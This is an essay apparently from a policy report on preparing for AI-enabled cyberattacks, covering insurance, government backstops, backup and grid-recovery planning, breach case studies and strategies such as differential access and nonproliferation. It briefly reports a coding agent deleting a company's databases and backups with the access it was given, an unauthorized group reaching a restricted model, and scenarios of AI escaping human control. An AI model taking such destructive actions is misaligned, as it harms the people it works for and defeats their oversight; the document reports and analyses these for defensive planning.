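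Coverage is most doubtful when there is no attacker, because many cyber policies pay only after unauthorized access. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS deleted the company's databases and backups in nine seconds, using access the company had given it. Dedicated AI policies can fill such gaps, but their limits are small compared with the largest developers' possible liabilities. Munich Re, for example, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. Others exclude systems whose decisions the customer cannot explain, which could rule out most large language models.

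Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect these worries to prove exaggerated. They point out that cyber insurance also began with tiny amounts of coverage and grew into a large business. This is a good precedent for ordinary losses, such as those from a single company's faulty chatbot. It is less reassuring about correlated losses, because cyber insurers still have no solution for them.

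The new hacking models have not made cyber insurance more expensive overall. Prices were still falling in October 2026, six months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, even though JPMorgan's chief executive had warned that AI had raised cyber risk tenfold (Sellers 2026, *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold*). Help Net Security attributes the long fall in American prices, which came as reported losses were rising, to insurers having more capital than they can use. In Sweden, however, prices have risen sharply and conditions have become stricter, according to Realtid's *Försäkringsjätte fyndar*.

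Munich Re expects AI agents to make attacks more frequent rather than more severe in the short term. Insurers can handle that fairly well, because they learn quickly from frequent small claims when a price is too low. Investors in cyber catastrophe bonds, who lose their money if a specified disaster happens, also seem calm. Willard (2026) reports in *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence* that the investment manager Man Group thinks existing bonds can withstand the disruption from Mythos. These judgments may be right, but no large correlated attack has tested them.

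### When the government takes the largest losses

Governments can afford correlated losses more easily than insurers, because they can borrow after a disaster instead of holding the money beforehand. If the government promised to pay all losses above $100 million in the example of correlated losses, the insurer would need $99 million of capital instead of $990 million and could charge each customer $8,920. The government would pay an average of $9 million a year. If it charged customers a fee to cover this, each would pay about $17,900 in total, a fifth of the price without the government's promise.

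The United States has two programs of this kind. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because no insurer would offer unlimited coverage for a nuclear accident. Each nuclear plant now carries about $500 million of private insurance. If the damage exceeded that, the owners of all American reactors would contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. Liability is capped there, and Congress would have to decide whether to compensate the remaining victims.

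The terrorism insurance program began in 2002, after insurers responded to the September 11, 2001 attacks by excluding terrorism from their coverage. Insurers must offer terrorism coverage and pay the first part of any losses. The government pays 80 percent of the rest, up to a total of $100 billion, and can recover some of it through a charge on policyholders. The program can cover a cyberattack only if the Treasury certifies it as terrorism, meaning an attempt to coerce the public or the government, so an attack for ransom would probably not qualify.

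*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes adapting the nuclear liability system to AI. Developers of the most advanced models would be strictly liable for catastrophes, up to a limit, and would have to buy insurance. Nobody else would be liable, so victims would know whom to sue. This approach suits accidents with a developer's own system better than criminal attacks, because the makers of vulnerable software can also prevent attacks and would have less reason to try if they weren't liable.

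A free government backstop can make everyone careless, so *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government charge developers according to their risk. Chase Cunningham, a former National Security Agency analyst, supports exploring a federal backstop for catastrophic cyberattacks, provided that companies prove they meet minimum security standards and still bear part of the loss. Both conditions can push companies to prepare before an attack.

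Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could also raise the cost of insurance so much that potential victims would end up worse off, since companies pass the cost on to customers. A cap on liability would limit this effect, but a low cap would bring back the problem that Weil wants to solve.

### Rules can come before prices

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act three months before the first full-scale American nuclear power plant started up. Nobody had data on nuclear accidents, but legislators could still decide who would pay, how much insurance an operator needed and where to cap liability. They made no such arrangements for terrorism before the 2001 attacks, and businesses struggled to buy coverage for more than a year afterward.

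Governments could set the same terms now for a large AI-enabled attack, and insurers could specify whether policies that don't mention such an attack cover it. Governments can also set up compensation funds in advance. The EU directive lets member states use such funds, preferably financed without public money, when the responsible company is bankrupt. Bernardi and colleagues suggest compensation schemes for attacks on critical infrastructure.

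Insurers can't set accurate prices until losses occur, so until then they have to rely on invented scenarios. Moneycab's *Beazley, Gallagher Re und Munich Re erweitern Modell zur Bewertung von Cyberrisiken* describes a model, which the three companies offer free to the industry, of how malicious software could spread losses through supply chains. Users can enter their own assumptions. A government could use a model like this to set a provisional fee for its backstop, then adjust the fee as claims arrive. If it waited until it could calculate the right fee, it would probably not set up the program until after a disaster.

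## Can recovery be prepared before the form of the attack is known?

A hospital that loses its computers needs much the same things whether a criminal locked them, a faulty update crashed them or an AI agent erased them. Doctors need another way to look up a patient's allergies, and technicians need clean copies of the hospital's software and records. The hospital can arrange both without knowing what will disable its computers, whereas a patch helps only against the flaw it removes.

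Bernardi and colleagues list redundancy (spare capacity that can take over) and rapid repair plans among the remedies for attacks on infrastructure. Toner suggests using the adaptation buffer to plan how the whole economy would recover from major AI-driven cyberattacks. Nearly all of this work can start without advanced AI, except searching a breached network for the attacker's other ways in.

### Backups that an intruder cannot change

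A backup on a connected server protects a company from a broken disk, but an intruder with an administrator's password can erase both the original and the backup. An offline backup avoids this because staff disconnect the tape or disk after each copy. An immutable backup stays connected, but the storage system blocks anyone, even an administrator, from changing or deleting it before a set date. Immutable backups are more convenient, but a flaw in the storage software could let an attacker change or delete them anyway.

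Even a good backup lacks any changes made since it was copied. Recent copies may also contain the intruder's software, so technicians often reinstall programs from the makers' originals and take only data from the backup. Older copies are useful because corruption can go unnoticed. If an intruder quietly corrupts records for 30 days, a company that keeps only two weeks of copies has no good ones left.

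In a restoration drill, technicians rebuild a system on separate machines using only the backup, and staff check that they can work with the restored system. They might find that the recovery instructions were stored on the server that is down, or that copying takes too long. Moving 500 terabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than four and a half days, even at full speed.

### Working by hand, and with spares

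Manual operation keeps the most important services running in the meantime. A hospital can print medication lists every few hours, store paper forms on each ward and have staff practice with them. After hackers cut power to parts of Ukraine in December 2015, utility crews drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls, which a utility can easily lose when it modernizes.

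Spare equipment matters most when an attack causes physical damage. Technicians can usually erase and reuse a compromised computer, but a utility has to replace a burned-out transformer. Large transformers are often built to order and can take two years or more to arrive, so a utility has to buy spares long before it needs them.

### Restarting a power grid

Most power plants need electricity to run their own pumps, fans and controls, so they cannot restart after a complete blackout without outside power. In a black start, grid operators begin with a few plants that can start alone, such as hydroelectric dams or gas turbines with their own diesel generators. Operators use the first plant to power a line to a second one, then reconnect customers in small blocks. If they add too many at once, demand exceeds supply and the restarted section shuts down again. Once several sections are stable,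 operators match their frequencies and join them.

Spain and Portugal had to restart their grids after a blackout on April 28, 2025, caused by a voltage problem, not an attack. Power was back across Spain's transmission grid in about 16 hours. Operators used hydroelectric plants that could start without outside power, and also drew electricity from France and Morocco. An attack that also disabled those neighboring grids would have cut off the outside supply. If a restart takes days, the batteries that run switches and radios at substations may run out before crews arrive.

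### Four recoveries

In June 2017, the NotPetya attack that hit Merck also disabled most of the computers at Maersk, the world's largest container shipping company at the time. Maersk reinstalled 45,000 PCs, 4,000 servers and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. Its chairman said such a job would normally take at least six months (CIO Dive). Employees meanwhile handled 80 percent of the usual volume by hand, but the attack still cost Maersk $250 million to $300 million, SecurityWeek reported.

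Maersk was also lucky. *Maersk's NotPetya Meltdown*, from the newsletter Business Knowledge, notes that the company rebuilt from one surviving piece of its identity infrastructure, the system that records who each user is and what they may access. According to Wired, this was a server in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected before the attack. An offline backup would have given Maersk the same protection.

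The second case was an accident. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices. It issued a fix the same day, but restoring nearly all the devices took almost a week, according to Silicon Republic. IBM's *Recent CrowdStrike outage* explains that many machines could not download the fix because they could not start up properly. Technicians had to start each of these in a restricted mode, change its files and restart it. CrowdStrike's chief executive said automatic recovery techniques later sped up the work (SecurityWeek).

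Delta Air Lines reset 40,000 servers by hand and lost $500 million in five days, its chief executive said in an interview that CIO Dive summarized. If the resets took all five days and each needed 15 minutes of a technician's time, Delta would have needed 250 people working eight-hour shifts. The insurer Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft directly lost $5.4 billion, according to ITPro's *Millions of devices bricked and $5.4 billion in losses*.

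The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) recovered much more slowly. After hackers broke in around August 31, 2025, it shut down its own systems to limit the damage (JLR, *Statement on Cyber Incident*, 2025). Production stopped for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), which rates the severity of cyberattacks in Britain, estimated a loss of £1.9 billion to the British economy, spread across more than 5,000 organizations. Most of the loss came from lost production at JLR and its suppliers. Some suppliers cut pay or laid off staff, and at least one took out a personally guaranteed loan.

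JLR could not build cars by hand the way Maersk moved containers. It first restored supplier payments and spare parts distribution, so that dealers could keep repairing customers' cars, according to JLR's update of September 25. Ashish Shrestha, its security chief at the time, said his team restored systems slowly to prevent a second attack (Muncaster 2026, *Russian Hackers Accused of Destructive Attack on Jaguar Land Rover*). He had more than 30,000 employees reset their passwords in person, because an attacker in control of an account could have reset its password remotely, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*.

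It is hard to say whether better backups would have helped, because JLR has not published the details. Synextra, an IT services company, says in its blog post *Jaguar Land Rover Cyber Attack* that organizations with offline, unalterable backups and well-tested plans often recover faster. That is plausible, but Synextra has a commercial interest in saying so.

One case provides some support for the idea that recovery can be prepared in advance. On March 11, 2026, the pro-Iranian group Handala Hack attacked the medical device maker Stryker and erased laptops, phones and other devices through Microsoft Intune, which companies use to manage their staff's devices remotely. Stryker rebuilt systems from protected backups while sales representatives took orders by hand, according to Fierce Biotech's *Stryker continues to bring hacked systems back online after patients delay surgeries*. Late deliveries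 still forced hospitals to postpone some operations.

Stryker reported on April 9 that it was fully operational, about four weeks after the attack (MassDevice). The disruption hurt its first-quarter results, but the company kept its forecast for the year, and second-quarter sales rose 9.4 percent to $6.6 billion (Cortigiano 2026, *Stryker's net sales climb 9.4% to $6.6B*). Another device maker, Boston Scientific, restored its operations by September 11 after a cyberattack in August. Its chief executive said it had probably lost orders while its plants and distribution centers were shut (Zipp 2026, *Boston Scientific fully restores operations after cyberattack*).

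None of these incidents is known to have involved AI. NotPetya predates today's language models, the CrowdStrike outage was a mistake, and the public accounts of the other attacks contain no evidence of AI use. Attackers don't always reveal their tools, though, and Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real operations.

### Fewer attacks or shorter outages?

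A company can estimate what outages will cost it with a simple formula:

*expected yearly loss = chance of an attack in a year × cost per day × days of lost output*

A day at half output counts as half a day of lost production. Counting these partial losses matters because a slow restart can cost as much as the shutdown. The Cyber Monitoring Centre put JLR's own loss at £108 million for each week without production in Britain, so five weeks cost £540 million. It assumed that output would rise steadily from October 8 until early January. About 13 weeks at an average of half output would cost another £700 million.

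Production was in fact back to normal by mid-November, according to Evo's *Jaguar Land Rover losses continue post cyber attack*. If output rose steadily until then, the restart cost JLR about £300 million, so the £1.9 billion estimate for the whole economy may be too high. These restart figures don't deduct the losses JLR could recover by building extra cars later.

Suppose a manufacturer loses £15 million for each day without production and has a 5 percent chance each year of an attack that stops production for 40 days. The last column also includes accidents, such as faulty updates, with the same probability and duration.

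| Preparation | Chance of attack | Days lost | Loss per attack | Expected yearly loss from attacks | Including accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 40 | £600 million | £30 million | £60 million |
| Halve the chance of an attack | 2.5% | 40 | £600 million | £15 million | £45 million |
| Halve the downtime | 5% | 20 | £300 million | £15 million | £30 million |
| Both | 2.5% | 20 | £300 million | £7.5 million | £22.5 million |

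Halving the chance of an attack and halving the downtime it causes reduce the average loss from attacks by the same amount. But halving the downtime also halves the loss from each attack, which could decide whether the company survives one, and it reduces the damage from accidents too.

Real losses are rarely the same every day. If the manufacturer has ten days of finished products in its warehouse, it loses only 30 days of sales in a 40-day outage and 10 days in a 20-day outage, so halving the downtime cuts the loss by two-thirds. Other costs don't depend on the length of the outage. If every attack also requires £200 million of investigation and rebuilding, halving the chance of an attack saves another £5 million a year, but a faster recovery doesn't reduce that expense.

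Better AI can also undo improvements in prevention more easily than improvements in recovery. A new model that finds flaws the company has not patched could push the chance of an attack back up to 5 percent, but it would not make reinstalling a server any slower. A company that has neglected both should therefore probably start with backups and drills, unless its main risk is the theft of secrets.

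### What no backup can restore

A recovery plan can help a hospital reschedule postponed operations, but it cannot help patients who have already died. It also cannot make stolen information secret again. Banks can replace stolen card numbers, but a leaked medical history has no such remedy. TechRadar's *It would be better to have a framework* reports that hackers took payroll records, internal documents and source code from JLR, and Handala Hack claimed to have stolen 50 terabytes from Stryker.

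Good backups may even encourage this kind of theft, because a criminal who cannot make a company pay to unlock its files can threaten to publish them instead. But a company without backups cannot count on being able to buy a key to unlock its files. According to a former FBI official whom Muncaster quotes, JLR's attackers seem not to have demanded a ransom, so there may have been no key for JLR to buy.

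Recovery also takes longer when many organizations need help at once. The Cyber Monitoring Centre points out that JLR was a single victim whose shutdown hurt its suppliers, whereas the CrowdStrike update disrupted thousands of companies at the same time. CrowdStrike's customers all needed the same simple repair, but after a wave of separate attacks, each company would need its own investigation.

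Suppose 20 specialist teams are available and each recovery takes one team three weeks. If 100 companies ask for help on the same day, the last 20 wait 12 weeks for a team. Recovery plans that look sound individually may fail together if they rely on the same few contractors or a shared stock of spare parts. Governments could decide in advance which hospitals, utilities and payment systems get help first. They could also train reserve technicians, since rebuilding a server takes much less skill than investigating a break-in.

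### What faster attacks would change

NotPetya spread automatically, faster than anyone at Maersk could respond, so a fast attack does not require AI. But NotPetya followed fixed instructions, while an AI agent could look for the backup server, work out when staff connect the backup disks and wait until then to attack. It could also attack thousands of companies through different flaws, which would produce the shortage of repair teams described above.

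A faster attack also leaves more machines to rebuild. Suppose a human intruder takes over 10 machines an hour and an AI agent takes over 500. If staff need two hours to get permission to disconnect the network, they have to rebuild 20 machines after the human's attack and 1,000 after the AI agent's. Giving the night shift authority to disconnect it within ten minutes would reduce the 1,000 to about 83.

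Attackers may also return during the recovery, as JLR feared. Technicians can rebuild on a separate network and check it before connecting it. JLR's employees could come to an office to reset their passwords, but a company whose staff work remotely would need to choose in advance the places where it would check their identities.

AI can also shorten parts of a recovery. At Hugging Face, it cut the analysis of an intrusion from days to hours. But it cannot deliver a replacement power transformer, and it helps little when someone has to restart a machine by hand.

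North American utilities tested some of these preparations in November 2025 during GridEx VIII, when they practiced responding to and recovering from simulated cyber and physical attacks on the grid. Such exercises can show whether the right people can reach one another and agree on what to do first. They are weaker evidence about whether equipment would work, because participants don't black out a real grid or erase a real company's servers. A utility has to test its black-start plants separately by disconnecting them and starting them without outside power. A hospital can run one ward on paper for a night, with the computers available in case something goes wrong.

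## Should effort go to early access, to delay, or to defenses that need neither?

Patching, DNA screening and backups compete for the same budgets, and people who worry about the same attacks disagree about what to pay for first. Some want to give defenders early access to the newest AI models. Others want to keep dangerous capabilities away from attackers, and still others want to spend mainly on defenses that work no matter who has the models.

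### Giving defenders access first

Differential access means giving defenders a capability earlier than other people, or in fuller form. Its advocates want restrictions to increase with the danger. Developers would promote low-risk capabilities to everyone, sometimes by releasing the weights. They would offer riskier ones only to vetted users, and the most dangerous only to a few defenders or to governments. The advocates have sketched four schemes.

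| Scheme | Who gets access | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator for infrastructure security | Many start-ups and established security companies | Build products that protect power grids and similar systems |
| Authorization for researchers | Many vetted security researchers | Search open-source software with abilities that other users cannot have, such as writing exploits |
| Rapid response group | A small group of trusted organizations | Fix flaws and improve threat detection soon after a new capability appears |
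| Attack testing as a service | Almost nobody except the operator | Run simulated attacks on other organizations' systems |

Project Glasswing was closest to the rapid response group. Its main weakness as a model for other programs is that it leaves out many of the organizations that most need help. A developer choosing whom to admit has to consider how important an organization is and whether it can use the model safely. Many hospitals and water utilities are important but have few security staff, so access tends to go to companies that already have good defenses. Supporters reply that some of these companies protect others too, since when Microsoft fixes a flaw, it sends the fix to all its customers. But that doesn't help a hospital that can't install the update, or one whose software comes from a company that no longer exists.

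Since August 2026, Anthropic has tried to reach more defenders by giving them a model's results but not direct access to it. Companies on its Enterprise plan can have Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scan their code and suggest patches, which a person must approve. Anthropic is also building the model into other companies' security products. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that someone who receives only a patch or a security alert cannot tell the model to write an exploit.

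This makes misuse harder, but a list of flaws is useful to an attacker too. Claude Security is meant for code the customer owns, so its safety depends partly on how well Anthropic can check ownership, since anyone can download open-source code and upload it as their own.

The new arrangement also leaves out people without an Enterprise plan. For open-source projects, Anthropic set up a fund with $35 million in credits for its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) objects that "credits are not maintainers". Glasswing's credits had the same problem. In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. It announced a program that sends engineers as well as models to the defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks. This should help understaffed utilities more than credits would.

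Differential access also gives a private company power over who is protected. According to The Next Web, Europe got access to Mythos only after a standoff. Anthropic is expanding direct access in collaboration with the US government, so a utility outside the US may depend on what Anthropic and the US government decide. Governments could reduce this problem by publishing criteria for access and letting rejected organizations appeal, though a company could still refuse to sell.

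Restricted models can leak, too. The Sociable's *Unauthorized access to Anthropic’s Mythos model raises AI security concerns* relays a Bloomberg report that a small group in a private online forum got access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced Glasswing. The group got in through an outside vendor and did not use the model for hacking. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a breach of its own systems. Defenders keep their head start over everyone else after a leak this small, but each added partner or vendor is another possible way in.

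Keeping one model private may not stop other people from getting its abilities. Vidoc Security tried to reproduce Mythos Preview's OpenBSD finding with publicly available models. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in all three runs and GPT-5.4 failed every time. Vidoc already knew which flaw to look for, which makes the task easier than searching without that knowledge.

Differential access mostly helps defenses that depend on the capability, since offline backups and call-back rules don't require the model. It can still make some of the other defenses cheaper. Part of Anthropic's $35 million fund will pay for designs that protect software against whole classes of attack, and a project could use that money to move to a memory-safe language.

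### Keeping the capability from attackers

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states should keep dangerous AI from terrorists in the way they keep uranium and nerve-gas ingredients from them. Their nonproliferation strategy has three pillars:

- **Compute security** means knowing where advanced AI chips are. Sellers would need a license that names the chips and the buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips stayed there. A chip could also estimate its own location from signal delays and shut down if someone moved it to a forbidden country.
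- **Information security** means protecting the weights of the most capable models from theft and leaks.
- **AI security** means building safeguards into models so that they detect and refuse malicious requests, much as DNA suppliers screen orders.

The case for these controls rests on the claim that AI often helps attackers more than defenders. A pathogen can spread faster than scientists can develop a treatment, and many viruses have no cure. Operators of critical infrastructure can leave software unpatched for years or decades, because the system cannot stop running or the software's maker has gone out of business. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that defenders can do better with software that is updated often, such as the Chrome browser. They would share a technology widely if it favors defenders, and restrict it if it favors attackers and could cause a catastrophe.

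Toner's main objection, described earlier, is that a fixed level of capability keeps getting cheaper to reach. Toner writes that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, are similarly pessimistic. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, they write that preventing access to what AI can reveal "seems impossible at the moment" because safeguards are brittle, open models are close behind the leading ones, and the United States cannot control foreign releases.

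The third pillar has had mixed results. In May 2026, Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of Mythos-class models, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic later made such a model, Claude Fable 5, broadly available but blocked hacking work that could serve either attack or defense. Such blocks also stop some legitimate defenders, so Anthropic has a program that relaxes them for vetted security teams.

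Unpatched infrastructure is a weak argument for permanent restrictions on dangerous AI capabilities, though it is a good reason to worry about attackers. If a utility cannot patch a control system for 20 years, a ban that holds for three years leaves the system exposed for the other 17. The utility would do better to isolate the system and keep manual controls. Biological threats are a stronger argument for restrictions, because even a few extra years would give governments time to install air filters and buy respirators.

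Toner and some of her opponents may disagree less than it seems. When she presses supporters of nonproliferation, many turn out to want open releases delayed by a year or two, better protection against theft and more time for defenders. She also supports short delays to give defenders more time. Many of these supporters are at least as worried about AI systems escaping human control as about criminals, and Toner says her argument doesn't cover that danger. She is much less confident that society could adapt to machines more capable than people.

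Her own strategy could also fail. She would not "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrived within a few years, during an economic or geopolitical crisis. But very fast progress also makes controls harder to set up in time, because states would have to agree on licenses, inspections and chip designs before the capability spread.

A delay gives people longer to finish any defense. For capability-dependent defenses, though, it helps only if defenders get the model in the meantime.

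### Speeding up defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The idea is to speed up defensive technologies, and he wanted them to work without giving a central authority more control. His approach therefore differs from a strategy that relies on a government or company to choose who gets the best models.

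Buterin divides defensive technologies into four groups, two for the physical world and two for the world of information:

| Group | What it protects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical defense | People and infrastructure | Local power generation, communication networks that survive a disaster |
| Biological defense | Health | Air filters, far-UVC lamps, vaccines |
| Cyber defense | Computers and data | Encryption, formal verification |
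| Information defense | People's ability to judge claims | Community Notes, a system on the social network X that shows a correction when users who usually disagree both find it helpful |

He separates the last two groups because people usually agree on who the attacker is in a break-in but may disagree about who is spreading a falsehood.

An earlier and broader idea is differential technology development, which Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues set out in a 2022 paper of that name. They argue that governments and funders should influence the order in which technologies arrive. A defense can be much more valuable if it arrives before the technology it guards against than if it arrives afterward. They would speed up technologies that reduce risk, including safer substitutes for dangerous ones, and sometimes delay those that increase it. D/acc focuses mainly on speeding up protective technologies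 and, following Buterin's preference, favors decentralized ones.

It is hard to decide what counts as defensive. For an AI system that finds software flaws, the label depends more on the user than on the system, since Mozilla can run it to protect Firefox and a criminal can run it to plan an attack.

A better test is what an attacker would gain from also having the technology. An air filter in a criminal's house does not make anyone else's air more dangerous, and a criminal's offline backup does not help them erase a hospital's backups. Passkeys and memory-safe languages also pass. Vaccines mostly pass, but a state that secretly vaccinated its own people could release a pathogen at less risk to itself. That would be a reason to share the vaccine widely rather than to avoid making it. Encryption protects criminals' messages as well as everyone else's, so it passes only for people who think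 its wide benefits outweigh the help it gives criminals.

Most technologies that pass this test are capability-independent, because a technology that works without any dangerous ability is of little use to an attacker. Flaw finders fail the test, though they may still be worth building. A funder following d/acc strictly would therefore fund air cleaning and verified software first, and for flaw finders would focus on who gets access to them.

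Buterin has since accepted that speeding up defenses may not be enough. In *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025), he considered what to do if AI far beyond human ability could arrive within a few years. He first suggested liability rules. If those proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two, to give people time to prepare. Large AI chips would need weekly approval from several international bodies to keep running. The approval would cover all of the chips or none, so nobody could use it to switch off only a rival's.

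Such a pause could delay the first appearance of a capability, but it would not remove models that people had already downloaded. It would also need preparation, because governments would have to get the controls into chips years before using them, and it would depend on far more international agreement than an air filter does.

In July 2025, Buterin responded to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a superhuman AI system kills most people with biological weapons. He objected that the scenario gave one AI system enormous technological power while leaving everyone else's defenses almost unchanged. People with similarly advanced medicine and sensors would be harder to kill. He still favored slowing down, but thought the possibility of strong defenses weakened the case for helping one trusted developer stay ahead of the rest. His objection is fair for defenses that improve with AI, though people would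 still have to manufacture and install them before the attack.

### When more capability on both sides helps the defender

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, 2019) describes cases in which greater investment by both attackers and defenders first helps the attacker and later the defender. When two armies are small, for example, an invader can find a stretch of border that nobody guards. Once the defender has enough soldiers to cover the whole border, that advantage disappears, even if the invader's army has grown just as much.

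Software flaws can work the same way, because a program that nobody changes has a limited number of them. In a simplified version, a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find the same share of them, searching independently. Defenders get some of their finds fixed on users' machines before an attack. The number of flaws that attackers can still use is:

*usable flaws = 100 × share found × (1 − share fixed × share found)*

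| Share that each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders fix all their finds | If they fix 80% | If they fix 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 30% | 21 | 23 | 26 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 | 40 |
| 70% | 21 | 31 | 50 |
| 90% | 9 | 25 | 58 |
| 100% | 0 | 20 | 60 |

Better tools help attackers at first in every column, because each side still finds many flaws that the other misses. If defenders fix every flaw they find, the danger peaks when each side finds half the flaws, then falls to zero. If defenders fix 80 percent of the flaws they find, the danger peaks when each side finds about 63 percent of all flaws. If they fix 40 percent, the danger never falls. Under these assumptions, better tools on both sides eventually help defenders only if defenders fix more than half of the flaws they find.

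Anthropic said in June that it hopes Glasswing will lead to "a permanent advantage for defenders". By November, maintainers had patched 12 percent of the flaws reported to them, and not every user had installed those patches. On those numbers, open-source software was still in the range where better tools help attackers more than defenders. The patched share will rise as maintainers work through their reports, and companies that scan their own code seem to fix flaws much faster. But a company that adds new code every week also adds new flaws, so it may never reach the point where few remain.

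The same formula shows the effect of early access. If defenders find 70 percent of the flaws and fix 80 percent of those, while attackers still find only 30 percent, attackers have about 13 usable flaws. Once attackers also find 70 percent, they have about 31. If defenders had used the head start to raise their fix rate to 95 percent, attackers would instead have about 23. Part of the gain from early access is therefore temporary, and the lasting part depends on how many of the flaws they find defenders fix.

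The model fits biology less well. Vaccine makers cannot cover every pathogen, because an attacker may be able to design a new one. More capability on both sides could therefore keep helping the attacker, as Hendrycks and colleagues fear. Air cleaning comes closer to complete coverage because it works against any airborne pathogen.

### Resilience as the default

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would make resilience the main policy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they define it as acting before harm occurs so that society can better limit the damage. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and think most protection against misuse has to come from outside the model.

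A model often lacks the information it needs to recognize misuse. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a scammer. Only the attacker's own software connects the email to a list of victims and a fake login page. Blocking every such request would stop a lot of honest work, but an email filter or a secure login can stop the fraud without anyone having to decide what the model should write.

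Narayanan and Kapoor also think nonproliferation makes society more fragile. If thousands of products rely on a few approved models, an attacker who finds a weakness in one model can exploit it in every product that uses that model. Computer worms exploited Microsoft Windows in a similar way in the 2000s. When only a few companies can build advanced models, few outside researchers can study their safety. And a society that has relied on secrecy has few other defenses when a model leaks.

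The most serious problem for this view is that some attacks may leave no time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that factories took nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain workers. Organizations still change slowly, but a small criminal group doesn't have to wait for regulators or a purchasing department. Slow adoption could therefore make the problem worse by holding back hospitals much more than the people attacking them.

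They can reply that resilience means preparing before the attack, so a sudden attack is a reason to start sooner. This argument works well for defenses that don't depend on the AI capability, but less well for those that do, such as AI-assisted patching. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automated flaw detection to favor defenders, but the calculation above suggests that whether it does depends on how quickly defenders install fixes.

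Resilience can also be hard to justify politically. Generous and colleagues note that governments have long been reluctant to spend scarce money on threats that may never materialize. It is easier to justify defenses with everyday uses, such as air cleaning, which can reduce ordinary flu, and backups, which help after a faulty update. A stockpile of spare transformers is harder to justify because it may sit unused for decades.

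Most of the policies that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would be useful even if they are wrong about the pace of AI. These include early warning systems, incentives for software developers to use AI defensively, and protection for whistleblowers. They admit an exception for policies that promote competition through open-weight releases, which would give more defenders good tools but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would pursue these policies cautiously and be ready to change course, which is possible with a subsidy but not with weights that have already been released.

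### Combining early access with delay

The earlier software example shows how the strategies fit together. Defenders get a hacking model in month 30 and attackers get one in month 36. Slow hospitals finish patching their systems 17 months after defenders get the model. A rewrite in a safer language, started at the forecast in month 0, is ready in month 40. The table shows the effect of moving the access dates by six months.

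| Policy | Attackers' access (month) | Slow hospitals patched (month) | Rewrite ready (month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 36 | 47, late | 40, late |
| Defenders get access six months earlier | 36 | 41, late | 40, late |
| Attackers get access six months later | 42 | 47, late | 40, in time |
| Both | 42 | 41, in time | 40, in time |

Earlier access doesn't help with the rewrite, and neither earlier access nor delay alone gives the slow hospitals enough time to patch. The company could also finish the rewrite in time without either policy by starting it six months before the forecast.

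These dates are harder to change in practice than in a table. A developer can give defenders earlier access only if an earlier version of its model is already good enough. Delaying its own release achieves little unless other developers, including those that release open weights, also wait.

Özcan and colleagues suggest combining delay with preparation. Developers would release weights in stages, opening a model only when there was credible evidence that people could manage its risks, while governments invested in preparing institutions. For a hacking model, the evidence could be that most users of certain widely used programs had installed the patches the model helped produce. A fixed six-month delay would be simpler, but it would end whether or not users had installed the patches.

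Such a rule also needs a deadline, so that a company that never installs patches cannot hold up a release forever. Other developers would have to follow the rule too. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. An agreement among the leading American developers would not bind the Chinese companies that make several of the best open-weight models, so defenders should plan for the least cautious developer's release date.
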